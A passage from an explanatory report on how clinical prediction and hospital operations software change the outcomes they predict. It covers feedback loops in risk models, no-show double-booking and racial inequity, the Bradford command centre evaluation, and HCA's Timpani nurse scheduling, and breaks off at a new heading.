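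The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. The hospital treats everyone or no one before deployment and only one of the two groups afterwards, while the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's care changes, so any change in the AUROC comes from that group. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC can't fall. The new policy is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone, because patients with a poor prognosis lose a treatment that worked, but beneficial if the hospital used to treat no one.

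Under these assumptions, an evaluator can tell whether the deployment did harm from whether the AUROC rose or fell, but only if they also know who got the treatment before deployment.

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | AUROC rose | AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those expected to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those expected to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
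| Those expected to do badly | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those expected to do badly | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row is closest to a deterioration alert, which brings extra treatment to high-risk patients. In that case, a falling AUROC can be a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments that went ahead without a proper trial. They don't recommend it as a routine test, because real models have many inputs and doctors treat some flagged patients but not others. Their numerical experiments suggest that a model can cause harm while its AUROC stays stable or rises, even without unusually strong treatment effects, and that the AUROC can rise by more than 0.1.

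They also suggest that a beneficial effect could help explain results like the low AUROC of Epic's sepsis model in the 2021 Michigan test, but it probably doesn't explain much of it. Prevention can't explain the 1,709 sepsis cases that the model never flagged. For the model's true sensitivity to have been 67% instead of the measured 33%, the alerts would have had to prevent about 2,600 of roughly 3,400 cases among flagged patients, or three in four. Prevention on that scale is hard to believe, because antibiotics given after a sepsis alert usually treat an infection that is already under way.

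A second result concerns calibration. If a model is well calibrated on old data and stays well calibrated once staff use it to choose treatment, then either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. In the worked example, calibration broke down because the treatment worked. Stable calibration is what most monitoring looks for, yet here it would mean that the model had made no difference to patients. (In practice it could also mean that two changes had cancelled out, for example if treatment improved while patients became sicker.)

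This applies only where acting on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. The London bed forecast can stay calibrated and still be useful, because finding more beds doesn't change how many patients need admission.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study the general problem under a name coined by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome that it aims to predict. The average error of such a model, its performative risk, is:

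PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ)

θ is the model's settings, such as the weights in a logistic regression. Z is one patient's measurements and outcome, ℓ is the model's error on that patient, and E is the average over patients. D(θ) is the population of patients and outcomes that results when the hospital uses model θ. Changing the model therefore changes the data, which ordinary training treats as fixed.

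A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model. In the worked example, no prediction is stable with a threshold of 15%, because a prediction above the threshold leads to a rate of 12% and one below it leads to 20%. With a threshold of 10%, alerts would continue after the first retraining, so the rate and the prediction would both stay at 12%.

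Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles at a stable model with nearly the lowest possible error when, roughly, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Alert thresholds violate that condition, because a patient whose predicted risk falls from 15.1% to 14.9% goes from probable treatment to none. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between model versions. In the example, the predicted risk would still approach the threshold, but more gradually.

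Stability is also a poor goal in itself. If the ECMO model predicts 0% survival for transplant patients, and all of them die because none of them get ECMO, the model makes no errors about them and is stable, since retraining would never change its predictions for them.

### Simulated retraining in intensive care

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated these effects with records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They trained a model on one period's records, then changed some outcomes in the next period's records to imitate staff acting on the predictions. If the model correctly predicted a death and the simulated staff prevented it, they changed the outcome to survival.

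The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives its main results.

| Simulation | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Training a new mortality model after a kidney injury model had been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Using both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

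The specificity losses were measured at a fixed sensitivity of 90% (HealthDay, 2023). In the worst loss reported in the preprint, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, when staff had prevented just 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. The share of survivors who set off a false alarm therefore rose from 56% to 73%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example.

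Successful treatment probably explains only part of the loss. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients with low scores, and that 1% of the patients the model had correctly rated as safe died as a result. Such deaths are hard to predict, so a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people. Specificity was 0.60 for a model that staff never used. Over repeated retraining, it averaged 0.48 when treatment prevented 5% of deaths and fell only to 0.41 when treatment prevented 50%, so the assumed neglect may account for a good part of the drop from 0.60.

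In the second simulation, using a model for kidney injury degraded the training data for a later mortality model. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Preventing some of the injuries also prevented between 18 and 185 of these deaths, depending on how well staff used the first model. The new mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to between 0.54 and 0.58, while its AUROC fell by at most about 0.03. A hospital that installs a mortality model years after a kidney model may not think to check for this effect.

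In the third simulation, two models scored the same patients at once. If a doctor gives fluids because of a kidney alert, the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results change, and a mortality score calculated an hour earlier no longer describes her. Effective accuracy is the share of predictions that are both correct and still valid when staff use them. It barely changed when staff acted on 10% of predictions, but at 75% it fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every score after each change in treatment. The Deterioration Index comes close to this by updating every 15 minutes, but Virtua's discharge model runs only once per stay.

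### Double-booking patients who may not attend

A missed appointment leaves a doctor idle, so some outpatient clinics double-book, giving two patients the same slot in the expectation that one won't come. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites simulations in which clinics did better when they chose which patients to double-book by predicted no-show risk than when they chose at random or overbooked every session by the same percentage.

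*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with five patients and four half-hour slots to explain who ends up waiting. The most efficient schedule puts a reliable patient at 9:00, two likely no-shows at 9:30, a third at 10:00 and another reliable patient at 10:30. If both 9:30 patients come, one of them waits half an hour, and so does the 10:00 patient. The 9:00 patient never waits, and the 10:30 patient waits only if all three likely no-shows come. If each likely no-show has a 60% chance of coming, the average wait for a patient who turns up is 9 minutes at 9:30, 11 at 10:00 and 6 at 10:30.

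Black patients in the United States miss more appointments on average, partly because they are more likely to have low incomes. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied a large specialty clinic where this was the case and found that leading scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. This figure comes from running the methods on the clinic's data, not from timing actual waits.

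The researchers then tried several corrections. Schedule cost combines patients' waiting time with doctors' idle time and overtime.

| Scheduling method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | None (the baseline) |
| No individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waits for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
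| Minimise waits for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Removing income-related data didn't close the gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. The last method, which changes what the scheduling software minimises but not the predictions, worked best and left the clinic almost as well off. But it requires the software to use patients' race, which some clinics may be reluctant to do and which may be illegal in some places.

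A self-fulfilling loop would form if long waits discouraged patients from coming back. They would miss more appointments, their predicted risk would rise, and the software would give them worse slots again. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such a loop exists, but neither they nor Samorani and colleagues measured whether patients who waited longer were less likely to attend later. The unequal waits justify correcting the schedule even if the loop is weak.

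Inaccurate predictions make double-booking worse, because more of the patients predicted to miss their appointments show up. Patel and colleagues pooled two outside tests of Epic's no-show model and found an AUROC of 0.62, below the 0.77 Epic reported.

Clinics can also use no-show predictions to offer patients help. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) summarises a randomised project at an American safety-net health system, where schedulers telephoned patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%. The no-show rate was 33% with the calls and 36% without them. Among Black patients it was 36% with the calls and 42% without, so the calls narrowed the racial gap in no-shows that makes double-booking unfair. A review Flagel cites found moderately certain evidence for such calls and only very uncertain evidence that overbooking has any effect.

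Another health system examined a vendor's no-show model whose inputs included ethnicity, religion and financial class. The health system rejected overbooking as inequitable and piloted extra outreach instead. No-shows at 12 clinics fell by 9% from the year before, although there was no control group.

When a clinic calls patients who are predicted to miss their appointments, each successful call turns a predicted absence into an attendance. If the clinic retrains its model on those records, it may stop calling patients who attend only because they are called.

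### What hospitals have observed

Most of the evidence on these loops comes from theory or simulation. Perdomo et al. and van Amsterdam et al. proved theorems, the ECMO and radiotherapy cases are hypothetical, and Vaid et al. simulated changes in outcomes.

Hospitals have seen predictions change care and then outcomes, which is the first half of the self-defeating loop. Feng and colleagues cite research on TREWS, the sepsis alert, that found clinicians became more likely to order antibiotics and ordered them sooner. In the CONCERN trial, fewer patients died on units where staff could see the scores.

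Stanford's study of the Deterioration Index comes closest to showing this feedback loop in a model's own data. Among patients who scored near the alert threshold, alerts reduced escalations of care, which make up most of the outcomes the index predicts. If Epic retrained the index on Stanford's records, the slightly sicker patients just above the threshold could look safer than those just below it.

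The same index may have the opposite effect on the records at RWJBarnabas, where high scores alert the rapid response team and the team's calls became more common. The index counts such a call as deterioration, so an alert that leads to a call can make the prediction look correct whether or not the patient was getting worse. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out a similar risk with readmission scores in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, because emergency staff may be more willing to readmit a patient whom a model has already labelled high-risk.

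None of these studies followed a hospital through the second half of the loop, in which retraining a model on altered records leaves patients worse off. One reason may be that hospitals have had few chances to observe it. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model kept its original weights. Version 2 trains on each hospital's own records, which include the effects of version 1's alerts at hospitals that used it.

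### Measuring accuracy when staff act on predictions

The easiest remedy is to record what staff do after each alert. In the worked example, 12% of the 1,000 flagged patients had the complication. If staff treated 800 of them, 12% is the rate to expect if the model is sound. If they treated only 100, the rate should have been 19%, and 12% would mean that the model overestimates risk. Without a record of treatment, the hospital can't tell which is the case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking affected patients promptly.

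A log of which predictions staff acted on does not show what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Vaid and colleagues tried using such a log to repair the training data, either by marking those patients or by leaving them out, but neither method fully restored performance. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) argues that marking treated patients can even make predictions worse. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model may learn to associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for patients whom treatment has made safer.

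A hospital can also judge the model only on patients who received usual care. In their work on the nausea model, Feng and colleagues showed that this can detect a change in calibration if either the records contain everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, or the untreated patients differ from the rest in a way that stays constant over time. The method also needs enough untreated patients. If clinicians come to trust the model enough to treat 99% of the patients it flags, only ten of the 1,000 remain untreated, and a decline in the model's performance could go unnoticed for years.

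#### Causal adjustment

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the alerts prevented and correcting the model's measured accuracy accordingly. For PPV the correction is:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in event rate caused by the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

If the 1,000 flagged patients come from a group of 10,000, 10% were flagged. Staff treated 800 people and lowered each one's risk by 10 percentage points, which prevented 80 events and cut the rate among all 10,000 patients by 0.8 percentage points. The corrected PPV is 12% + (0.8% ÷ 10%), or 20%, which matches the true figure.

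In simulations where the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed positive predictive value was off by about 65% and the observed sensitivity by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

The correction's main weakness is that it relies on an estimate of the treatment's effect. If treatment lowers risk by 10 points but the hospital estimates 5, the corrected PPV is 16%, and the model will seem to have gotten worse when it hasn't changed. Hospitals can easily underestimate the effect because treated patients are usually sicker to begin with, which makes treatment look less effective than it is. A hospital can adjust for the differences between patients that it has recorded, but it has no way to test whether it has recorded them all.

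The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome, one prediction per patient, and a model that influences staff only through alerts. This excludes continuously updated scores that staff can see at any time, such as the Deterioration Index.

#### Hold-out groups

A hospital does not need to estimate the treatment effect if it keeps a hold-out group, made up of randomly chosen patients whose model output is hidden from staff. In the example, 20% of the flagged patients in this group would have the complication, which shows that the model is still accurate. The rate among the other flagged patients would be 12%, and the difference shows how much the alerts help.

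The ethical objection is that patients in the hold-out group may miss care they would otherwise have received. Ansari and colleagues consider this most serious once a tool has become part of standard care. In the worked example, a hospital needs about 250 flagged patients in the hold-out group to measure a PPV of 20% to within about five percentage points. Alerts prevent eight complications per 100 flagged patients, so about 20 of the 250 would have a complication that an alert could have prevented. If the hospital withheld 10% of its alerts, it would need two and a half years to reach 250 patients.

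This objection depends on the alerts working, and a hospital often doesn't know whether they do. In the trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, patients whose alerts were hidden went to intensive care no more often than the others. If a model is used to withhold treatment, as in the ECMO case, being in the hold-out group could save a patient's life. The case for a hold-out group is therefore strongest when a hospital introduces or substantially changes a model, and weaker once a good trial has shown that the alerts save lives.

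Hiding the output for individual patients doesn't fully separate the groups, because a nurse who has learned from the alerts may watch every patient more closely. Trials that randomise whole units, as CONCERN did, reduce this problem. Balcarcel and colleagues favour such trials where feasible, but warn that they are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found only a few such trials.

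Flagel argues that a system that acts on its own predictions should randomise how it acts. Reminder calls are an easier place to start doing this. A clinic that flags 500 patients but has time to call only 400 could choose which 400 at random. This would be somewhat less efficient than calling the 400 with the highest scores, but the attendance of the 100 who weren't called would show how accurate the predictions were, and comparing the two groups would show how much the calls helped.

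## Bed management: the Bradford command centre and length-of-stay prediction

Bed-management software is harder to test in a randomised trial than phone calls to patients are, because a hospital can't easily run half its beds on a new system and half on the old one. Evaluators usually have to compare a hospital with its own past or with a neighbour. Researchers made both comparisons at Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, and had problems with each.

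Bradford's command centre is a room where the staff who allocate beds and arrange transfers sit together in front of shared screens. Building Better Healthcare's *Bradford announces AI-powered hospital command centre* (2018) reported that algorithms would help staff prevent bottlenecks. The hospital trust hoped to shorten stays, deal with more emergency patients within four hours, avoid opening extra wards in winter and cancel fewer operations. It regularly had more than 96% of its beds in use, and emergency attendances had risen by over 40% in a decade.

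The centre officially opened on 12 November 2019. GE HealthCare, its supplier, said in *Bradford Teaching Hospitals Set to Transform Care with Command Centre* (2019) that patients were already getting home sooner and that winter pressures were causing fewer cancellations, but it gave no figures. Winter had barely begun, and the company did not expect the centre to be fully operational until the following spring.

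### Who acts on the screens

*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) describes software that is simpler than the artificial intelligence and machine learning mentioned in the publicity. The software collects data from the hospital's record systems, applies fixed rules to them, and shows the results on nine displays called tiles, which update about every three minutes. One tile compares free beds with demand on each ward. Others list patients waiting to move, unfinished discharge tasks, patients whose NEWS-2 scores are getting worse, and "outliers", who are on a ward meant for a different kind of patient.

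Site matrons, who are senior nurses, do most of the work that follows. A matron looks for patients in the emergency department who are waiting for a bed, then for a ward with space. If a bed has stayed empty, she reads the patients' notes to find out why and may telephone the ward to ask. From about 9:00 she visits wards that expect to discharge patients that day. She returns by 11:30 to compile a midday report, copying figures from the tiles by hand.

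The staff also make decisions that can't be left to the tiles. They delayed one transfer so that a patient with diabetes could eat first. When a ward's staff say their patients are too ill for them to accept another, the centre's staff check how many have high NEWS-2 scores. If only one does, the ward may just need help with washing and feeding, and the centre can send a healthcare assistant instead of a registered nurse.

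### Comparing Bradford with its past and with Huddersfield

Johnson and colleagues interviewed or observed 36 staff and analysed hospital records from January 2018 to August 2021. Their comparison site was Huddersfield Royal Infirmary, about 15 miles away, although the records covered the whole Calderdale and Huddersfield trust. Some of the same researchers published the safety results separately in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023).

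They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and measures how far later results depart from it. In its simplest form:

outcome in week t = a + b × t + c + d × (weeks since the change)

Here a is the starting level and b is the old weekly trend. The last two terms apply only after the change, where c is the immediate jump and d is the difference in slope. Suppose the average wait starts at 120 minutes and rises by one minute a week. A hospital introduces new software after 26 weeks, and the wait in week 40 is 150 minutes. The old trend would have reached 160 minutes by then, so the wait is ten minutes shorter than expected. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the software look harmful, because the average wait before the change was about 133 minutes.

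The method can't separate the effects of two changes that happen together. Bradford activated its command centre on 1 December 2019, and the researchers dated the start of the pandemic to March 2020 in their statistical model. That left 13 weeks in which the centre was active before the pandemic.

In July 2018, before any tiles existed, Bradford had also begun a wider programme to improve patient flow, so Mebrahtu and colleagues estimated a separate change for each phase. The table shows deaths as a share of emergency admissions, with changes in percentage points.

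| Phase | Bradford's average | Modelled change, Bradford | Modelled change, Huddersfield's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, January to June 2018 | 1.5% | | |
| Flow programme, from July 2018 | 1.1% | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Tiles introduced, from May 2019 | 1.0% | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Centre activated, from December 2019 | 1.7% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Hospital-wide training resumed, from May 2021 | 1.1% | −2.5 | −3.1 |

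Mortality fell by at least as much at the trust without a command centre, and none of the differences between the two trusts was statistically significant.

The size of the changes also casts doubt on the method. Mortality that averages 1.5% can't fall by 2.5 points. The reported fall is the gap between actual mortality and a projected trend. Actual mortality in the last phase was 1.1%, so the projection must have been roughly 3.6%. Six months of data from before the first change is very little to support a projection three years ahead.

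Readmissions within 72 hours fell at Bradford and rose at the other trust, and the difference was significant. But Bradford's average dropped from 8.2% to 6.8% during the flow programme, before the tiles arrived, and then stayed between 6.7% and 6.9%. Most of the later gap came from the other trust, where the rate nearly doubled, probably because something else changed there.

When the researchers treated only the technology as the change, they found no significant effect on mortality, readmissions or sepsis after surgery. They also found no significant effect on length of stay in either analysis, but those estimates were very imprecise. After activation, the estimated change in average stay was a fall of 1.7 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 10.3 hours to a rise of 6.9. Bradford admitted about 152 emergency patients a day over the study, so the results can't rule out anything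 from freeing about 65 beds to needing about 44 more.

### Whether the centre "does work"

In the study's plain-language summary, Johnson and colleagues say that the command centre "does work". A few sentences later, they say they could not measure its direct impact on patient flow and safety because the pandemic had disrupted normal operations so much.

Both statements are defensible if "work" means that staff can run a hospital from the centre, which the researchers watched them do for 78 hours. Staff said the centre gave them one place to take problems that crossed departments, when before they might have made five phone calls to find someone who could help. During the pandemic, a new tile showed COVID-19 test results for patients on ordinary wards, potentially before the patients' own doctors had seen the results. A hospital might reasonably want all this even if average waits stayed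 the same. However, many of the people quoted had leadership roles, and they were recalling a period when the pandemic and the new system arrived almost together.

The phrase "does work" here does not mean shorter waits or fewer deaths. Johnson and colleagues say in their scientific summary that the interviews and observations suggest major improvements in patient flow, safety and data quality "have yet to be achieved".

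Even without the pandemic, the short baseline would have left the researchers with weak evidence. Managers from the comparison hospital visited Bradford and copied parts of the centre, which made the two sites more alike. The researchers also couldn't get data for all the safety measures they had planned to use.

The supplier, GE HealthCare, has since published a more favourable result. Its *Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS FT Command Centre* reports that the trust rose from 119th to fifth of 140 on the national standard for emergency care. This doesn't contradict the evaluation, whose records ended in August 2021. The ranking can't show how much the command centre contributed, because it also reflects how the other 139 trusts did and everything else Bradford changed.

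### Why wards may delay updating the record

GE said in 2019 that staff would spend less time searching through computer systems. The researchers instead saw them constantly ringing wards for current figures. One member of staff filled in a form comparing each tile's numbers with those in the live system.

They had good reason to check. The centre estimates how many beds will become free partly from expected discharge dates, which ward staff must keep current. At one meeting, a senior clinician reported that 24 patients had dates that had already passed and 62 had no date at all. Those 86 patients would fill about one in nine of the hospital's beds. Nurses had also found a quicker way to record transfers, but it didn't send the message the software needed to update the bed display, so the display was wrong until the hospital retrained them.

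Some errors may have been deliberate. Interviewees suggested that staff in some areas delayed recording empty beds to gain time for their other patients, though nobody measured how often. Once a nurse records an empty bed, the command centre can see it within minutes and assign someone from the emergency department. If a patient leaves at 10:00 and the nurse waits until noon to record it, she gets two hours to catch up, but someone in the emergency department waits two hours longer for a bed that is already empty. This is another feedback loop, because using the data to assign work changes what people enter.

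Staff on the wards and in the emergency department also felt watched. One clinical staff member described going to the emergency department when a patient had waited two and a half hours without a plan, and said this upset everyone because it felt like "stepping on their toes". The centre's staff can see the whole hospital, but a ward nurse may know that a bed is empty because it is broken or because the next patient needs a side room. If the centre's staff treat every delay as a failure to follow instructions, they may lose the cooperation their data depend on.

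The evaluation did not settle whether the centre improved record-keeping. Some managers said it had forced staff to use the electronic record properly. Yet the share of emergency visits with no treatment time recorded rose from about 30% in January 2018 to 67% in February 2020. Johnson and colleagues attribute the worse data to the pandemic, but most of the rise came before it. The centre may not be to blame either, because most of the data problems the team traced arose when the data were extracted for research.

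### How a freed bed can move the queue

Suppose ten patients a day need to move from the emergency department to a medical ward. Each day, five ward patients go home and three move to a rehabilitation ward, which frees only eight beds, so the queue in the emergency department grows by two a day.

The command centre then finds two more medical patients each day who are ready for rehabilitation. The rehabilitation ward still has only three free beds a day, so staff put the extra two patients in surgical beds while they wait.

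| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needing a medical bed | 10 | 10 |
| Medical beds freed | 8 | 10 |
| Growth of the emergency queue | 2 | 0 |
| Patients ready for rehabilitation | 3 | 5 |
| Rehabilitation beds freed | 3 | 3 |
| Growth of the rehabilitation queue | 0 | 2 |

The emergency department's figures now look excellent, but the hospital still admits ten people a day and discharges eight. The other two wait in surgical beds, and soon the hospital will have to cancel operations.

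Patients in different queues can also need beds on the same ward. *Planning for predictable emergency admissions to improve patient access and flow* describes a trauma and neurosurgery ward that took both overnight emergency admissions and patients leaving intensive care. If the ward always gives the next bed to the emergency patient, intensive care may fill with people who no longer need it.

A shorter stay, by contrast, gives the hospital real extra capacity. When arrivals and departures balance, the number of occupied beds is:

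beds occupied = admissions per day × average stay in days

With ten admissions a day and an average stay of five days, patients fill 50 beds. If staff arrange medicines and transport earlier and cut the average stay to four and a half days, patients fill 45. The average has to count each patient's whole time in hospital, because moving someone to another ward shortens the first ward's average without freeing a bed overall.

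Bradford's emergency department records are consistent with waiting having shifted from before assessment to after treatment, but they don't prove that it did. The average time from arrival to assessment fell from 34 minutes before the flow programme to 24 in the phase after activation, while the time from treatment to the end of the visit rose from 90 minutes to 143. The pandemic could have caused both changes, and more than half of the visits in the later phase had no treatment time recorded.

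### Claims from other hospitals

Most reports of large benefits from command centres come from hospitals or suppliers describing their own systems. The 2018 announcement cited 60% faster transfers from other hospitals and 25% shorter emergency waits at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Johnson and colleagues quote a Johns Hopkins report of a 46% improvement in transfers. The two transfer figures may cover different periods or measures, and neither is quoted with a comparison hospital.

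The review *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* finds "strong support" for the approach but also calls the literature sparse. Some of the support comes from much smaller systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, for instance, the average emergency department stay fell from 6.69 to 4.75 hours after the department introduced a new information system. This before-and-after comparison covered only one department, so it provides little evidence about managing beds across a hospital.

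Grosman-Rimon, Wegier and colleagues (2024), in *A command centre implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed a Toronto community hospital from 2016 to 2021. Most of the researchers worked for the hospital. Their study was descriptive, so, like the Bradford study, it cannot easily separate the centre's effects from the pandemic's.

Complaints need checking as well. Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026) quotes Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse at a protest against the data company Palantir. Lloyd said that its software often puts patients who don't need isolation into infection rooms, leaving none for those who do. This fault is plausible and would be serious. But Lloyd works in primary care, the article names no hospital where this happened, and many of the nurses interviewed weren't sure whether their own hospitals used the software.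 A hospital could test the claim by checking how many patients in its isolation rooms had a recorded reason to be there.

### The Chicago length-of-stay model

A discharge tool can also free beds by directing help to the wrong patients. At the end of 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals began building a model to predict how long patients would stay. The hospital planned to assign case managers to patients likely to leave early, to remove anything that might delay their discharge.

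The scientists started with clinical data, then found that adding a patient's postcode made the model more accurate. Nordling reports in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* that postcode was one of the best predictors of length of stay. Patients from poor and mostly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have directed the extra help towards richer, mostly white patients.

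The team seems to have caught the problem before the hospital used the model. In the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*, Marshall Chin, a physician and ethicist there, says that the model "would have led" to this result and that the prospect horrified the analysts. Neither account mentions a patient who was disadvantaged, confirms that the model was never used, or explains whether the team removed the postcode, rebuilt the model or abandoned it. Chin does say that the analysts began working with the hospital's diversity and equity committee on formal fairness checks during development.

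Adding the postcode would have looked like an improvement on a standard accuracy test. The fault lay in the plan to give case managers to the patients expected to leave soonest, as if a short expected stay meant that help would be useful. Suppose two patients are both well enough to leave after two days. One has a daughter waiting to drive her home, and the other will stay for five days because nobody has arranged home care. The model correctly predicts that the first will leave sooner, so she gets the case manager, who might save her an hour. The plan was therefore inefficient as well as unfair, because the same case manager could have saved the second patient up to three days.

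Reversing the ranking wouldn't necessarily fix this. The scientists didn't know why patients from poorer areas stayed longer, and some may have been sicker. A case manager can arrange home care but can't make pneumonia clear up faster. The hospital would need to predict how many days of delay its help could prevent, which is harder than predicting length of stay because the records don't show what would have happened with different help.

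Removing the postcode might not be enough either. In the study of clinic overbooking, Black patients still faced longer waits after the researchers removed socio-economic data. Chin suggests adjusting the model's thresholds so that different groups receive an equal share of case managers. That would divide the help more fairly between neighbourhoods, but within each neighbourhood, case managers would still go first to patients who were likely to leave early without help.

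## Nurse scheduling at HCA Healthcare: the Timpani system

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, schedules many of its nurses with Timpani, software it developed with the data company Palantir. HCA says Timpani saves managers many hours and balances experience across shifts. Some of its nurses say it leaves shifts understaffed and ignores their requests. The public figures don't settle the dispute, partly because the two sides count different things.

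### How software builds a roster

Rostering software usually works in two steps. It forecasts how many nurses each shift will need, then chooses who works when. In a simple version, the second step looks for the roster with the lowest total of:

labour cost + a × (nurses missing from shifts) + b × (requests refused)

The roster must also follow fixed rules, such as having at least two nurses trained in intensive care on every shift, or giving nobody more than three 12-hour shifts in a row. The weights a and b determine what the software gives up when it can't satisfy everyone. Suppose an agency nurse costs $400 more than a staff nurse, and the weight on a refused day off is $100. The software will refuse three nurses their days off rather than pay for one agency nurse. If the hospital raises the weight to $500, the software will pay for the agency nurse to avoid refusing even one request.

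INFORMS's *New Research Finds Data-Driven Staffing Model Delivers Major Cost Savings* describes a broadly similar system that schedules on-call anaesthesiologists. Its developers say the method would extend to nurses, and that the results depend on short-term forecasts, whether staff can move between locations, and the fairness rules.

The forecast also involves a choice. In this invented example, the number of nurses a shift needs follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

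| Nurses scheduled | Shifts with too few nurses | Average number of spare nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 11 | 25% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 9% | 2.1 |
| 13 | 2% | 3.0 |

A hospital that staffs to the average will be short of nurses half the time, even if its forecast is perfectly calibrated. To cover 90% of shifts, it needs about 12 nurses, 20% more than the average. Staffing to the average makes sense only if being one nurse short is no worse than having one to spare. If being short is about nine times as bad, it makes sense to staff for 90% of shifts. This example does not describe Timpani, but it shows why a scheduling system's objective matters.

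Scheduling software cannot make up for a shortage of nurses. A unit that needs ten nurses on each of 14 weekly shifts has 140 places to fill, which takes 47 nurses working three shifts each. With 42 nurses, it can fill only 126 places without overtime or agency staff, leaving it one nurse short per shift on average.

### What HCA says about Timpani

In 2023, soon after HCA and Palantir began working together, two HCA managers explained the system at a Palantir event. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*, each nurse has a profile listing their preferences and the roles they can fill. The software uses these profiles and a forecast of patient numbers to generate a schedule, which a manager then reviews.

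HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) says Timpani takes in thousands of inputs and runs "millions of scenarios". Elsewhere HCA Healthcare calls it "a rules-based logic algorithm", while Michael Schlosser, the executive in charge of the company's digital projects, says machine learning predicts how busy units will be. Both descriptions could be accurate if a machine-learning forecast feeds a rule-based scheduler. The descriptions don't give the weights assigned to competing goals, so an outsider can't tell how Timpani balances fully staffing a shift against cost or a nurse's day off.

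HCA launched the system at nine sites in 2023 and planned to add 80 hospitals in the first half of 2024. In April 2025, it expected to pass 100 sites by the end of that year. Schlosser said in KFF's *AI at Scale* (2026) that 130 hospitals had the system by May 2026.

The company also says it designed the tool with nurses, who asked the company to prioritise the mix of experience and licences on each shift. One user, Kalli Lynch, who coordinates a small neonatal intensive care team in Tennessee, finds it easy to enter requests and make changes from a phone.

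HCA's most consistent claim is that managers save time. In 2023 it said the time they spent producing schedules had fallen from between 10 and 20 hours a month to one. The abstract of Schlosser's June 2026 paper, *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, gives two to three hours per scheduling cycle and reports that more than 1,000 nursing departments use the tool. Even the later figure would be a large saving, and it's believable because building a roster by hand is slow.

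But HCA's figures cover only managers' time, and nurses told Wired that they now spend more of their own time trading shifts and filing appeals. Nobody appears to have measured that extra time. If a manager saves 12 hours a month on a unit with 40 nurses, an extra 18 minutes a month from each nurse would cancel the saving.

### The nurses' complaints and HCA's percentages

Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises an investigation of Timpani that Wired published in autumn 2026. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, said that "no one is happy with Timpani", and five nurses at other locations made similar complaints. They alleged that it routinely schedules too few nurses, or too few experienced ones, especially on Sundays. The two nurses named as its users, Retzloff and Lee Barker, are leaders in National Nurses United,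 a union that represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses. The accounts are first-hand, but they come from too few people to show how common the problems are across 130 hospitals.

HCA spokesperson Harlow Sumerford denied that the company designed Timpani to cut staffing at patients' expense. He said HCA aims to have caregivers with the right skills available while considering their preferences, and that it keeps improving the tool in response to nurses' feedback.

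#### Days off

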